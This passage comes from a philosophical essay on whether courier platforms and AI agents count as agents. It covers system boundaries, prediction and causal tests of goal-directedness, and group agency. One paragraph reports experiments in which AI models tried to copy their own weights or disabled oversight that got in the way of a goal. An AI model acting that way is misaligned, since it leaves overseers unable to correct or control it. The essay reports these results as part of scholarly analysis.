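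The comparison with motion is imperfect because no formula converts a verdict about the software into a verdict about the firm. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one description of the passenger into the other by subtraction, but somebody has to examine the firm to reach a verdict about it. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of frames and a proof of their claim to later work. Their frame also mixes two kinds of choice. Choosing a boundary determines which system is under discussion, while choosing what counts as a goal determines what "agent" means, much as choosing a minimum height determines who counts as tall. People who disagree only about what "agent" means can clear up the disagreement by stating their definitions.

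Some frames are still better than others. Describing a rock as aiming for the bottom of the hill adds nothing to what we can predict from gravity. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive or explanatory power as one possible way to choose between frames. Their argument does establish that a verdict is incomplete without its frame. In practice, the main danger is changing the frame halfway through an argument, as when someone includes the couriers to say that the platform can find its way round a city, but leaves them out when counting its staff.

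### Three boundaries for each system

The table shows how a courier platform and an AI agent fare on the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues as the boundary widens.

| What is inside the boundary | Sets itself apart | Source of its activity | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatch software | No | Partly | No |
| Software and firm | Largely | Yes | Arguably |
| Software, firm and couriers | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
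| Language model | No | No | No |
| Model and tools | No | Yes, once started | No |
| Model, tools and people it can hire | No | Yes, once started | Unclear |

The dispatch software has some control over its dealings with couriers because it can change the conditions they respond to, for example by raising the pay for a long pick-up. But the firm decided what the software should minimise, and the software would soon stop running if nobody paid for the servers.

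Adding the firm improves the result considerably. Deliveries bring in money, the money pays engineers, the engineers keep the software running, and the software arranges deliveries. Each process depends on another and sustains another, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The firm also has something at stake, because it will cease to exist if it loses money for long enough. It can also revise its own aims. The philosopher Peter French, whose account Fourie summarises, argued that a corporation's organisation chart and decision rules combine the intentions of individuals into a corporate decision. Someone might object that company law and the shareholders impose the firm's boundary and purpose from outside, which is why the table has "largely" and "arguably" instead of a plain yes.

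The couriers fit less well. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2024) discusses whether groups can be agents in this sense. The main critic in that discussion is John Mingers, who objects that a group doesn't produce its members, and that they can leave it or belong to several groups at once. A cell makes its own proteins, but a platform doesn't make its couriers, and a courier may have two rival apps open at the same time. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann had proposed that the parts of a social system are communications, not people. On a courier platform, the parts would then be offers, acceptances and delivery reports, each of which leads to the next. Mingers replied that Luhmann never explains how the communications arise from the people.

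The test of Barandiaran and colleagues also concerns processes, so it can include a courier's deliveries for the platform without including the rest of her life. But it would also include the cooking of a kitchen that serves only the app's customers, because the kitchen depends on the platform and helps to sustain it. A pub that gets a tenth of its orders through the app would stay outside. Most people wouldn't draw the platform's boundary there, though an economist might accept it. The mismatch suggests that a test designed for cells doesn't fully suit businesses. Even if the couriers are inside the boundary, showing that they share an aim with the firm requires a separate test.

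A language model on its own is a stored set of numbers from which a program computes text, and it does nothing between requests. Miehling and colleagues draw the system's boundary around the model and its tools, and count other people as part of the environment. This larger system is much more active than the model alone. For example, if it opens an account on a booking site, it gains access to pages it couldn't reach before, which changes what it can do next.

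The software still has nothing at stake, because it will run equally well tomorrow whether or not the train ticket gets booked. Suppose an AI agent rented its server with money it earned from jobs and shut down when its balance reached zero. Failure could then threaten its own continued activity, which is close to what Barandiaran and colleagues require. But someone else would have written the rule that connected the balance to the server, and the agent would not make or repair its own hardware the way a cell makes and repairs its own parts.

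The widest boundary, around everyone the AI agent can hire, is implausible. If all the people with profiles on RentAHuman were parts of any AI agent that could hire them, two rival agents connected to the site would share nearly all their parts, including people who had never heard of either agent. A better candidate is a boundary that includes a person only if the agent has hired them, and only for as long as the job lasts.

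### When a hired worker is a part

The argument for counting outside resources as parts of a system comes from the philosophy of mind. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) uses the example of Tetris, a computer game in which players turn falling shapes to fit gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to select the button, while turning it in the mind takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit. If this process took place inside the head, everyone would call it part of thinking, so Clark and Chalmers see no reason to call it something else just because it takes place on a screen.

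Clark and Chalmers's best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he decides to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. Since the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. By similar reasoning, a courier who reads an office's opening hours off the door for an AI agent plays the same role a camera would. If the camera would be part of the system, it is hard at first to see why the courier isn't.

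Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that being coupled to something doesn't make a thing part of it. Two tennis players respond to each other at every stroke, and if one walks off, the other has to stop, but neither is part of the other. The objection defeats any argument that a courier is part of the system just because the software can't deliver the form without one. It is less damaging to Clark and Chalmers, who also require that the resource is generally there when needed and does work that would count as thinking if it happened in the head. The philosopher Brie Gertler rejects their conclusion because she holds that the disputed boundary marks off the self, so moving it affects every theory that involves selfhood. This worry is less pressing for a platform, which may be an agent without having a self.

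A courier also differs from a notebook in having goals of her own. Tomczyk argues that a person and an artefact can together meet the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, although the person supplies the intention to act. In Otto's case, the intention to see the exhibition is his, not the notebook's. When an AI agent hires a courier, the software passes on the goal and the courier does the physical work and exercises judgement, though her own goal may simply be to earn the fee.

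Whether she is a part or a supplier depends partly on how reliably she is available. Otto carries his notebook everywhere, whereas someone hired through a marketplace may be free for only one afternoon. A large pool of workers can be reliable even if no individual worker is. Suppose each nearby courier accepts an offer with probability *q*, independently of the others, and the software can ask *n* of them in turn. The probability that somebody accepts is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If *q* is one half and there are five couriers, that is about 97 per cent. But the couriers' decisions aren't independent, because something like a storm may keep most of them at home at the same time.

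Whether a person counts as part of the system also depends on how closely it controls her work. A courier who follows the app's turn-by-turn directions while it tracks her position is more like a part than one who receives an address and a deadline and works out the rest.

A worker whom the software could replace in a minute can still be part of the system rather than a supplier to it, just as skin cells are part of a body even though it replaces them all the time. If a platform replaces every courier who leaves, the role is a permanent part of the platform, whoever fills it. A one-off errand creates no such role, because once the courier has delivered the form, a successor would have nothing to take over.

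The freedom to refuse is the best reason not to treat a worker as a part of the system in the way that Otto's notebook is. Unlike a notebook, a courier can turn down a job because the pay is too low, which shows that she has goals of her own and is an agent whether or not the platform is one. Penalties such as the forced breaks on the Finnish platform Alpha make refusing harder without removing the choice. She might still be a member of a larger agent, as someone who is free to resign can be a member of a committee, but that takes more than being available and following instructions.

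Judged this way, a person who delivers one form for an AI agent is a supplier. A busy platform's courier pool is a borderline case, because the pool is always available and closely tracked but its members can refuse work. If a salaried employee sits at a screen all day and must answer within a minute any question the AI agent sends her, it would be reasonable to count her work as part of the system. If she also chose the software's steps, she would be controlling it remotely, which would be a reason to doubt that the software itself was acting.

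### Whether only living systems are agents

In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that algorithms are not agents and never will be, however large or sophisticated they become. A cell manufactures itself by making its own proteins and fats, maintaining the conditions in which they fold and fit together, and controlling what crosses its membrane. Jaeger says this gives it a goal that nobody assigned to it, which is to stay alive. An algorithm, by contrast, gets its instructions, objectives, data and computing environment from people, so if it acts at all, it acts on somebody's behalf. This also applies to language models, because people set them the task of completing text, however general that task may be. Jaeger accepts that algorithms may outdo people at particular tasks, so better performance alone would not refute him.

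Barandiaran and colleagues regard life as sufficient for agency but not necessary, and suggest that a set of habits that sustain one another might also generate norms. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* (2025), Barandiaran still grounds agency in autonomous systems far from equilibrium, which need a constant supply of energy to keep their organisation. An artificial system could in principle be one. Tomczyk likewise expects that an artificial agent, if anyone ever builds one, will work like an organism without being biologically alive.

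Some AI models have behaved as if they were trying to preserve themselves. Miehling and colleagues cite experiments in simulated settings in which models tried to copy their own weights, the numbers that make up the model, or disabled oversight that interfered with a goal. This doesn't refute Jaeger, since a system may protect itself only because it can't finish an assigned task if someone switches it off. But he also counts training as an outside source of goals, so it is hard to think of any behaviour by a trained model that would count against his view.

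A more promising reply is that acting for a goal doesn't depend on where the goal came from. A guide dog stops at kerbs because a trainer taught it to, and a lawyer argues for whatever result her client wants. Jaeger could answer that the dog and the lawyer are living things, which adopt other people's goals to get food or a fee. But that only explains why they adopted the goals. The dog's stopping is goal-directed because the dog sees the kerb and stops to keep its owner from stumbling, and a machine with a camera could stop for the same kind of reason. Cummins adds that no decisive test distinguishes a system's own goals from imposed ones. Even a bacterium that swims towards sugar, described purely as a mechanism, looks like something an engineer might have designed.

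The difference Jaeger identifies is still real, because a cell has its own existence to lose and the bin robot doesn't. But it concerns autonomy in ends, which the minimal definition of an agent doesn't require. Jaeger's conclusion also applies only to algorithms. A firm includes living people, and Tomczyk argues that some groups can meet the conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues through their living members. Someone who accepts Jaeger's view must therefore deny that the dispatch software is an agent, but can consistently say that the firm running it is one.

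## Testing whether the system pursues a goal

People may agree that the system in question is the dispatch software, without the firm or the couriers, and still be unsure whether it pursues a goal. Software that sends the nearest courier to every order may have the goal of delivering food quickly, or it may only be applying a rule that happens to produce quick deliveries. A device description is an account that gives only a rule from inputs to outputs and mentions no goal.

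There are two main ways to choose between a goal description and a device description of a system. In the prediction test, an observer checks which description better predicts the system's behaviour. In the causal test, an experimenter changes what the system's actions lead to and sees whether it starts to act differently.

### The intentional stance

The prediction test grew out of Dennett's standard, by which all that matters is whether attributing beliefs and desires to a system successfully predicts what it does. In what he calls the physical stance, we predict a thing's behavior from its make-up and the laws of physics. We can instead take the intentional stance, treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it would believe and want in its position, and predicting that it will do whatever serves those wants. Someone who expects a chess program to save its queen is taking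 the intentional stance and doesn't need to know anything about the program's code.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. A falling stone follows a parabola, which Newton's laws explain but a wish to reach the ground doesn't. A thermostat is a borderline case because "if the room is colder than the setting, start heating" and "keep the room close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. For a program that plays the board game Go, the intentional stance is much more useful, because "it wants to win" is a short description, while a full device description of its neural network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. The intentional stance is more useful even if the network only reacts to the current position and never searches ahead.

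### Comparing a goal with a rule

Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. The observer starts with two equally probable hypotheses, that the system is an agent and that it is a device. An agent could have many goals and a device could follow many rules, so each hypothesis uses a mixture, which is a weighted average of the predictions from all the goals or all the rules. If the agent mixture assigns probability *A* to the observed behaviour and the device mixture assigns it probability *D*, then by Bayes' rule the probability that the system is an agent, given that behaviour, is *A*/(*A* + *D*).

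Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving through a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device reacted only to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent headed for one of the balloons, and either could make mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than a hundred million times as probable under the device mixture as under the agent mixture. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was over 900 times as probable under the agent mixture. A clumsy trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, was still strong evidence of agency. They attributed this to the difficulty of reaching that balloon at all.

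When the triangle moved at random, the calculation gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device, although neither mixture predicted its path well. The calculation compares only two hypotheses, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other predicts the path even less well.

In another trial, the triangle set off for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. A mixture of agents that each kept a single goal predicted this movement worse than the device mixture did. When Orseau and colleagues allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent mixture predicted it much better than the device mixture. An observer of AI agents also needs to allow for changes of goal, because users often change a request halfway through.

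### Ten orders and four couriers

Suppose an observer watches dispatch software assign ten orders, each to one of four couriers. She considers four goals the software might have: the shortest wait for the customer, the lowest total pay for couriers, an equal share of work for each courier, and the highest customer ratings. For each order, each goal has one best courier. The software assigns nine of the ten orders to the courier who would give the customer the shortest wait.

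An agent with that goal chooses the best courier with probability 1 − *ε* and one of the other three with probability *ε*. A particular series of nine best choices and one mistake therefore has a probability of (1 − *ε*)⁹ × *ε*/3. The observer doesn't know the error rate *ε*, so she averages over all values from 0 to 1. For *k* best choices out of *T*, the average is

(1/3)^(*T* − *k*) × 1/(*T* + 1) × 1/C(*T*, *k*),

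where C(*T*, *k*) is the number of ways of picking *k* things out of *T*. With nine best choices out of ten, this is 1/3 × 1/11 × 1/10, or 1/330. The shortest wait is one of four goals, each with a weight of 1/4, so it contributes 1/4 × 1/330, which is about 0.00076. The other goals add almost nothing if they fit the assignments no better than chance.

The device mixture treats each context separately. A context is whatever the device reacts to, such as a combination of district, hour and weather. The first time a context comes up, the mixture gives each courier a probability of 1/4. If the ten orders come from ten different contexts, the device likelihood is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, and the probability that the software is an agent exceeds 0.99.

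Suppose instead that all ten orders come from the same context and the software sends the same courier nine times. The device mixture predicts these choices much better, because its probability for that courier rises with each repetition, from 1/4 to 2/5 to 3/6 and so on. The product of these probabilities, including the one for the exception, is 0.00035. The probability that the software is an agent drops to about 0.68.

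Even 0.68 seems too high. An observer who sees the software send the same courier nine times out of ten learns that it favours her, but not why. The agent hypothesis scores higher mainly because it has only an error rate to fit, whereas the device mixture spreads its probability over every way of dividing the work among four couriers.

The result for ten different contexts has a more serious weakness. Every device in the mixture treats each context separately, so the mixture doesn't include "send the nearest courier" as a single rule. Suppose the observer adds this rule, with a weight of 1/4 and the same treatment of errors, and the nearest courier would always arrive first. The rule then fits the same nine of the ten assignments as the goal does, and the two hypotheses tie.

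| What the observer compares with the four goals | Agent likelihood | Device likelihood | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for ten different contexts | 0.00076 | 0.00000095 | Over 0.99 |
| Separate rules, but one context ten times | 0.00076 | 0.00035 | 0.68 |
| "Send the nearest courier", with weight 1/4 | 0.00076 | 0.00076 | 0.50 |

If the observer gives the rule a weight of *w* instead, the probability of an agent is about ¼/(¼ + *w*). A weight of 1/100 gives 0.96. The answer therefore depends heavily on how plausible she found the rule before she watched any orders. One way to set the weights is by length, halving a rule's weight for every extra bit needed to write it down. But a sufficiently general programming language can also express "work out what serves this goal best, and do it" as a rule. Orseau and colleagues note that describing an agent as a device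 then adds at most a fixed number of bits. They present their result as a subjective probability that depends on the observer's background knowledge.

An observer can break a tie between a goal and a rule only with orders on which they disagree. Suppose that in three of the ten orders the nearest courier is across a river and another courier would arrive sooner. The software sends the faster courier all three times and makes its one mistake on one of the other seven orders. The goal still fits nine assignments, but the rule now fits only six, so the rule's likelihood before weighting is 1/81 × 1/11 × 1/210, or 1/187,110. The goal's likelihood is 567 times as high, and with equal weights the probability that the software is an agent is about 0.998.

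A defender of the device description can then suggest a better rule, "send whoever would arrive soonest". This rule again fits as well as the goal does, and it is hardly longer. It seems to me that the prediction test can't go much further for a dispatcher with one fixed aim, and that the dispatcher belongs in the same category as the thermostat.

An AI agent gives the observer more evidence. Suppose an agent books ten different journeys, each from a list of twenty fares, and chooses the cheapest fare nine times. With four candidate goals, the agent likelihood is 1/4 × 1/110 × 1/19, or about 0.00012. If every list counts as a new context, the device likelihood is 20⁻¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. As before, a short rule such as "sort by price and take the first" would remove the gap. But the same software may also repair a program and post an errand, and "it does what the user asked" covers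 all three jobs, whereas a rule about fares covers only the bookings.

The best competing device description is probably that the model continues a text the way a competent assistant would. This description also covers all three jobs, and it may better predict some mistakes, such as a confident report of a booking that never went through. It is hard to say which description is simpler, because "what a competent assistant would do" already refers to someone with goals.

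### Changing what actions lead to

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object that such a calculation uses only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would reduce the flow as well as anything built for the purpose, so a goal would describe its effect accurately, but only by accident. They add that the calculation is of little use when a system has very few options, because a complete description of a single yes-or-no choice is already so short that mentioning a goal can't shorten it.

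"Discovering Agents" proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets prices to make a profit would set them differently if it learnt that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if somebody widened the pipe.

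In the paper's main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.3.

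An experimenter now moves the cheese so that it is on the right with probability 0.1. Choosing right yields cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.3, and choosing left yields it with probability 0.7. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will start choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times out of four. If the experimenter makes both changes at once, they cancel out and right is again the better choice. A mouse with a reflex to switch sides whenever something changes would wrongly choose left in this last case.

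Kenton and colleagues represent the experiment with two kinds of variable. Object-level variables record what happens on one occasion, such as which way the mouse chose, where it ended up and whether it got the cheese. Mechanism variables record how each of these depends on its causes. Here they are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the chance that the cheese is on the right. An intervention is a deliberate change to one part of a situation to see what else changes. To test whether the mouse is an agent, the experimenter intervenes on the chance that the cheese is on the right and checks whether the mouse's decision rule changes.

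Mechanisms in nature are usually independent of one another. For example, temperature depends on altitude in the same way even if people move from the coast to the mountains. A decision rule is an exception if it shifts when somebody changes what the decisions lead to, and Kenton and colleagues use such shifts to locate decisions and goals in a causal diagram.

An experimenter can also separate what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. The mouse responds to how slippery the ice is, which could be because it wants to stand on a particular square or because it wants the cheese there. To tell these apart, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for example by handing it out at random. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. The experimenter can also stop the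 mouse's choice from affecting where it goes. The mouse then has no reason to respond when the cheese moves, so a system that still changes its choice is responding to the cheese for some other reason.

The test works only if the system can find out about the change. A mouse that doesn't know about the change will keep going right at first, however much it wants cheese, so the experimenter has to repeat the trial until the mouse has had time to learn. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method finds the right agents also relies on strong assumptions, including that every agent makes the best choice in every situation. Real systems don't, so a system that fails to adapt may still have a goal but lack the information or skill to pursue it.

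### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on whenever the room is too cold, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent, because it doesn't adapt to the change. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would probably have built it to switch the heater on when the room is too warm. The thermostat and the process that created it therefore form a larger system that does adapt, and that system is an agent by their definition.

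Kenton and colleagues treat AI systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards, in the same way. During training, the program's policy changes when its actions start to have different effects, so the training process counts as an agent. Engineers usually freeze the policy after training, and a frozen policy generally doesn't count as one. Kenton and colleagues consider it an insight, though an inconvenient one, that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

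This makes the causal test stricter than List and Pettit's definition. Pettit's robot can follow a bin that somebody has moved without changing its policy, because the bin's position was always one of its inputs. A harder trial would be to swap the robot's wiring so that "left" turns it right. Unless its engineers gave it a way to learn from the error, it will drive away from the cup and fail the test, even though it has representations and a goal. Passing the causal test is therefore good evidence that a system has a goal, but failing it shows only that the system can't revise how it pursues one.

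A dispatch program with the fixed rule "send the nearest courier" fails the test much as the thermostat does. If a bridge closes, so that the nearest courier needs 20 minutes and one slightly further away needs 8, the program still sends the nearest. The experimenter has to check which courier the program assigns, because riders can take detours that hide the failure when only deliveries are measured. If engineers notice the late meals and rewrite the rule, the program and the engineers together pass, but only because the engineers adapted.

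Retraining a program can change whether it passes the test. Suppose the program predicts each courier's travel time, and an automatic process adjusts the predictions every night to fit that day's deliveries. After enough 20-minute trips, the program will send the courier who needs 8 minutes, even if nobody at the firm has heard about the bridge. The program and its nightly retraining pass as one system, at least for changes that show up in the delivery records. The program alone still fails because its rule is fixed during any one day.

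Cutting a link also helps to identify the retrained program's goal. Couriers might begin to tap "delivered" a few minutes before they reach the door. If the program then gives more orders to those who tap early, it is pursuing short recorded times, which served customers only while the records matched their actual waits.

Kenton and colleagues describe a related problem with systems that recommend content. Such a system might push users towards extreme views because extreme users are easier to predict. An earlier proposal was meant to remove the incentive to change users' opinions by having the system maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. If engineers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations alters the predicted clicks, and so alters the recommendations.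 The system then adapts to its own influence on people, as a system trying to influence them would.

The same thing could happen on a courier platform. If a firm retrains its dispatch program on records of which offers couriers accepted, the program may learn that couriers accept worse offers after a long wait. It could then make them wait, although nobody at the firm chose that policy. An experimenter could test for this by changing how waiting affects acceptance and checking whether the program then changes the waits.

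### Telling an AI agent about a change

An experimenter can describe a change to an AI agent in words, so the agent need not fail as a frozen policy does, even though its model's weights usually stay fixed while it works. Suppose the agent booking the train to Bristol has found a ticket for £48 on one site and £52 on another. Before paying, it learns from a notice that the first site adds a £9 fee. If the agent is trying to keep the user's costs down, it will switch to the £52 ticket, because the first one now costs £57.

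A single switch would be weak evidence, because the agent may move away from any site that carries a warning. In a control run, both sites add £9, and the agent should stay with the first. The notice also mustn't recommend the other site, because a switch could then show only that the agent follows recommendations. In a further run, the user mentions that her employer pays the same flat amount whatever the ticket costs, and that she keeps none of the difference. If the agent's goal is to reduce her costs, fees should no longer affect its choice. If it still avoids them, it is probably pursuing a low price whether or not that saves her money.

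It is more reasonable to read "policy" as the agent's way of choosing between tickets, which the notice can change, than as the complete function from everything the model reads to its next action. On the second reading, the notice is just another input and leaves the function unchanged. But one could describe a person's brain at a given moment in the same way, and Kenton and colleagues count people as agents partly because one can easily tell them, in ordinary language, what has changed. It would be inconsistent to treat the notice as new information for a person but only as input for a model.

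By the same reasoning, a dispatch program with a live feed of road closures adapts when a bridge closes. The program and the AI agent then differ in the range of changes they can adapt to. The program can adapt only to the kinds of change its engineers provided an input for, whereas the agent can adapt, in principle, to any change that somebody can describe to it. A verdict from the causal test should therefore come with a list of the changes the experimenter tried. The verdict also depends on which variables the model includes, since Kenton and colleagues point out that leaving one out can change which of the others look like decisions or goals.

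### Puppets and look-up tables

Pettit excludes remote-controlled puppets and machines that look up each response in a prewritten table. Both can pass the prediction test, because they could behave exactly as an agent would, and we could then predict their behaviour from a goal just as well as a real agent's.

The causal test can expose a puppet if the experimenter controls who learns about the change. A puppet starts going left when its operator learns that the cheese has moved, but not when only the puppet is told. The founders whom Reece Rogers found micromanaging their supposedly autonomous bots on RentAHuman may have been running something close to puppets. One could check by giving a bot information that affects its task while its owner is asleep.

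An AI agent that follows instructions would be a puppet only if the user chose each click, in which case the user would be doing any adapting.

A look-up table is harder to expose. If its designer foresaw that somebody might move the cheese, she will have written an entry for that case, and the machine will turn left at the right moment. She did all the adapting when she wrote the table. An experimenter could expose the machine with a change she hadn't foreseen, but if the table is complete there is no such change, and only inspecting the machine would reveal how it works. Even for a conversation of ten exchanges, with twenty possible messages at each, a complete table needs 20¹⁰ entries, or about ten trillion, for the tenth exchange alone.

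Like such a table, a frozen language model has its responses to every possible input settled before anyone uses it. But nobody wrote those responses. A table with a reply to every possible page of ordinary text would be far larger than any model, so the model must compute its replies from parts that it reuses. It therefore can't be a literal table, but this doesn't establish that any of those parts functions as a goal. The fixed dispatch rule also computes its answers, but it is closer to what Pettit excludes because its engineers decided in advance what it should do in every kind of case it can distinguish.

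### Measuring how far a system pursues a goal

Both tests are more useful when they allow for degrees. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts from Dennett's idea and scores a system by how much better a goal predicts its behaviour than random guessing does. In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best prediction based on the goal also gives 0.8 to the cheese and 0.2 to the other side. The average logarithm of the probability it assigns to what the mouse does is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. For random guessing, the average is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

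A dispatcher that chooses the best of four couriers nine times out of ten would score about 0.95 per order, out of a possible 1.39. Unlike Orseau and colleagues' calculation, this measure doesn't compare treating the system as an agent with treating it as a device. The score therefore stays the same even if a short rule such as "send the nearest" explains the dispatcher's choices, so a high score doesn't show that the system is an agent instead of a device.

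MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for a goal that it can't affect. For example, a dispatcher that sends couriers out exactly in time with the tides scores zero for the goal of controlling the tides. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. The researchers mention that one could give the mouse that runs away a negative score.

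In an experiment in a simulated world with a cliff, the score for a known goal fell as the goal became easier to reach. If almost any behaviour would succeed, success is weak evidence of what the system was trying to do. For example, an observer would have almost nothing to measure if a dispatcher worked in a town where every courier is five minutes from every restaurant.

The score depends heavily on the outcome that the investigator chooses. Any rule without randomness gets the maximum score if its "goal" is to perform the actions it performs. For this reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would tell us little. A better test would score the agent on whether the ticket exists and what it cost, and would include the user's request among the variables, since the request determines what counts as success. The score can also change when the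 circumstances change. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions of the kind Kenton and colleagues use might separate a real goal from one that merely happened to fit the behaviour so far, but they leave this to future work.

A system may do badly because it isn't trying or because it isn't able. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the extent to which a model uses the abilities it has towards the goal it has been given. Let *R* be the model's average result, *R*₀ the average result of random choices, and *R*\* the best result possible with the model's actual abilities. Then

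goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀)/(*R*\* − *R*₀).

A model scores 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, even if they are poor, and 0 if it does no better than chance.

In one task, Everitt and colleagues had a model build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimetres tall, and each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. The model could take any number of measurements and average them, so with enough measurements it could pick the right blocks. Everitt and colleagues estimated *R*\* from a separate task, in which the model only had to find the height of one block. If random pairs average 15 centimetres, a model's measuring skill would allow it to reach 17 (*R*\*), and its towers average 16.5, then it scores (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75.

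The study tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Many models that could measure a block well when that was their only task took too few measurements when measuring was the first step in building something. Prompts that urged them to try hard helped only a little. All eight models are now well over a year old, and the study left out models that reason at length before answering because these often made up the environment's responses. Its results are therefore weak evidence about the models that AI agents run on today.

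This score assumes that a system could do better or worse with the same abilities. That assumption suits a model that measures carefully in one task and carelessly in the next, but it hardly fits a fixed dispatch rule, whose abilities and behaviour are the same thing and which would score 1 almost by definition. A low score doesn't mean that a model isn't an agent, since people also cut corners on goals they really have.

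The most recent study, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026), examines both a model's behaviour and what goes on inside it. Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, find its way through grids with walls. The model saw the whole grid as text and moved one square at a time. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. When Arghal and colleagues rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal, they found no significant difference in its performance. A model that had only learnt a habit such as "go right and down" should have done worse on some of these versions.

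They also ran something close to a causal test. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal, and the model had to fetch a key to open it. It did so every time. They then removed the door, making the key useless. If the model had fetched the key only to open the door, it should now have ignored it. It still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key.

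These figures are weaker evidence against goal pursuit than they may seem. The model collected the key automatically on entering its square, so some of the pick-ups may have been accidental. About half of all random moves would bring the model closer to the key anyway, and only around 3 per cent of its moves were non-optimal. On the whole, the model adapted when the key lost its use, but it still tended to move towards the key, perhaps because keys in mazes are normally useful. In grids with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67 per cent of runs. It reached the goal in 71 per cent of runs, compared with 76 per cent in the same grids without a key.

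Arghal and colleagues then trained probes, small programs that try to read particular information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered some of the model's next moves and a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's actions broadly fitted this map. A move that an observer would judge to be a mistake from the move alone may therefore be a sensible step towards a goal that the model has slightly misplaced. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes recovered less about the layout and more about the next step.

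Arghal and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone can't establish a system's goals. They cite Rajcic and Søgaard, who argue that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or several agents are involved, and both conditions are common on a courier platform. The probes are also limited, because a model doesn't always use the information that a probe can read from it. They also provide more evidence about the model's representations than about its motivation. A system could record where the goal is without tending to go there, and the main evidence that this model has such a tendency is still that it usually goes to the goal.

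## Testing whether the participants form one agent

A courier firm contains many agents, because its managers, engineers and couriers all have goals and act on them. Whether the firm itself is also an agent is a separate question. Ten people at a bus stop all want the bus to come and watch the road for it, but nobody thinks the queue wants anything. By contrast, when a jury finds a defendant guilty, the verdict belongs to the jury, and no juror could have returned it alone.

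List and Pettit hold that a group is an agent if it meets, as a whole, the conditions that Pettit's robot meets. A group's representations are hard to specify when its members disagree. If the group is taken to believe whatever most of its members believe, its beliefs can contradict each other.

### The discursive dilemma

Suppose the three directors of a courier firm are deciding whether to deliver after midnight. They agree that the firm should do so if enough customers would order and enough couriers would work, and not otherwise. These two factual questions are the premises, and the decision is the conclusion. The directors vote as follows:

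| | Enough customers? | Enough couriers? | Deliver after midnight? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not. The board accepts each premise by two votes to one, so under its own rule the firm should deliver after midnight. But the board also decides, by two votes to one, that the firm shouldn't. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

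If each director answers both factual questions by tossing a coin, the contradiction arises about 9 per cent of the time, in 6 of the 64 equally likely combinations of answers. In a large group it can be almost certain. Suppose each of 1,001 shareholders says yes to each question with probability 0.6, with every answer independent of the others. About 600 will say yes to each question, but only about 360 (0.6 × 0.6 of the total) will say yes to both and vote to deliver.

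Contradictory majorities are harmless in an opinion poll, but an agent has to act on its beliefs. A firm with these three beliefs would have reason both to hire night staff and to send them home.

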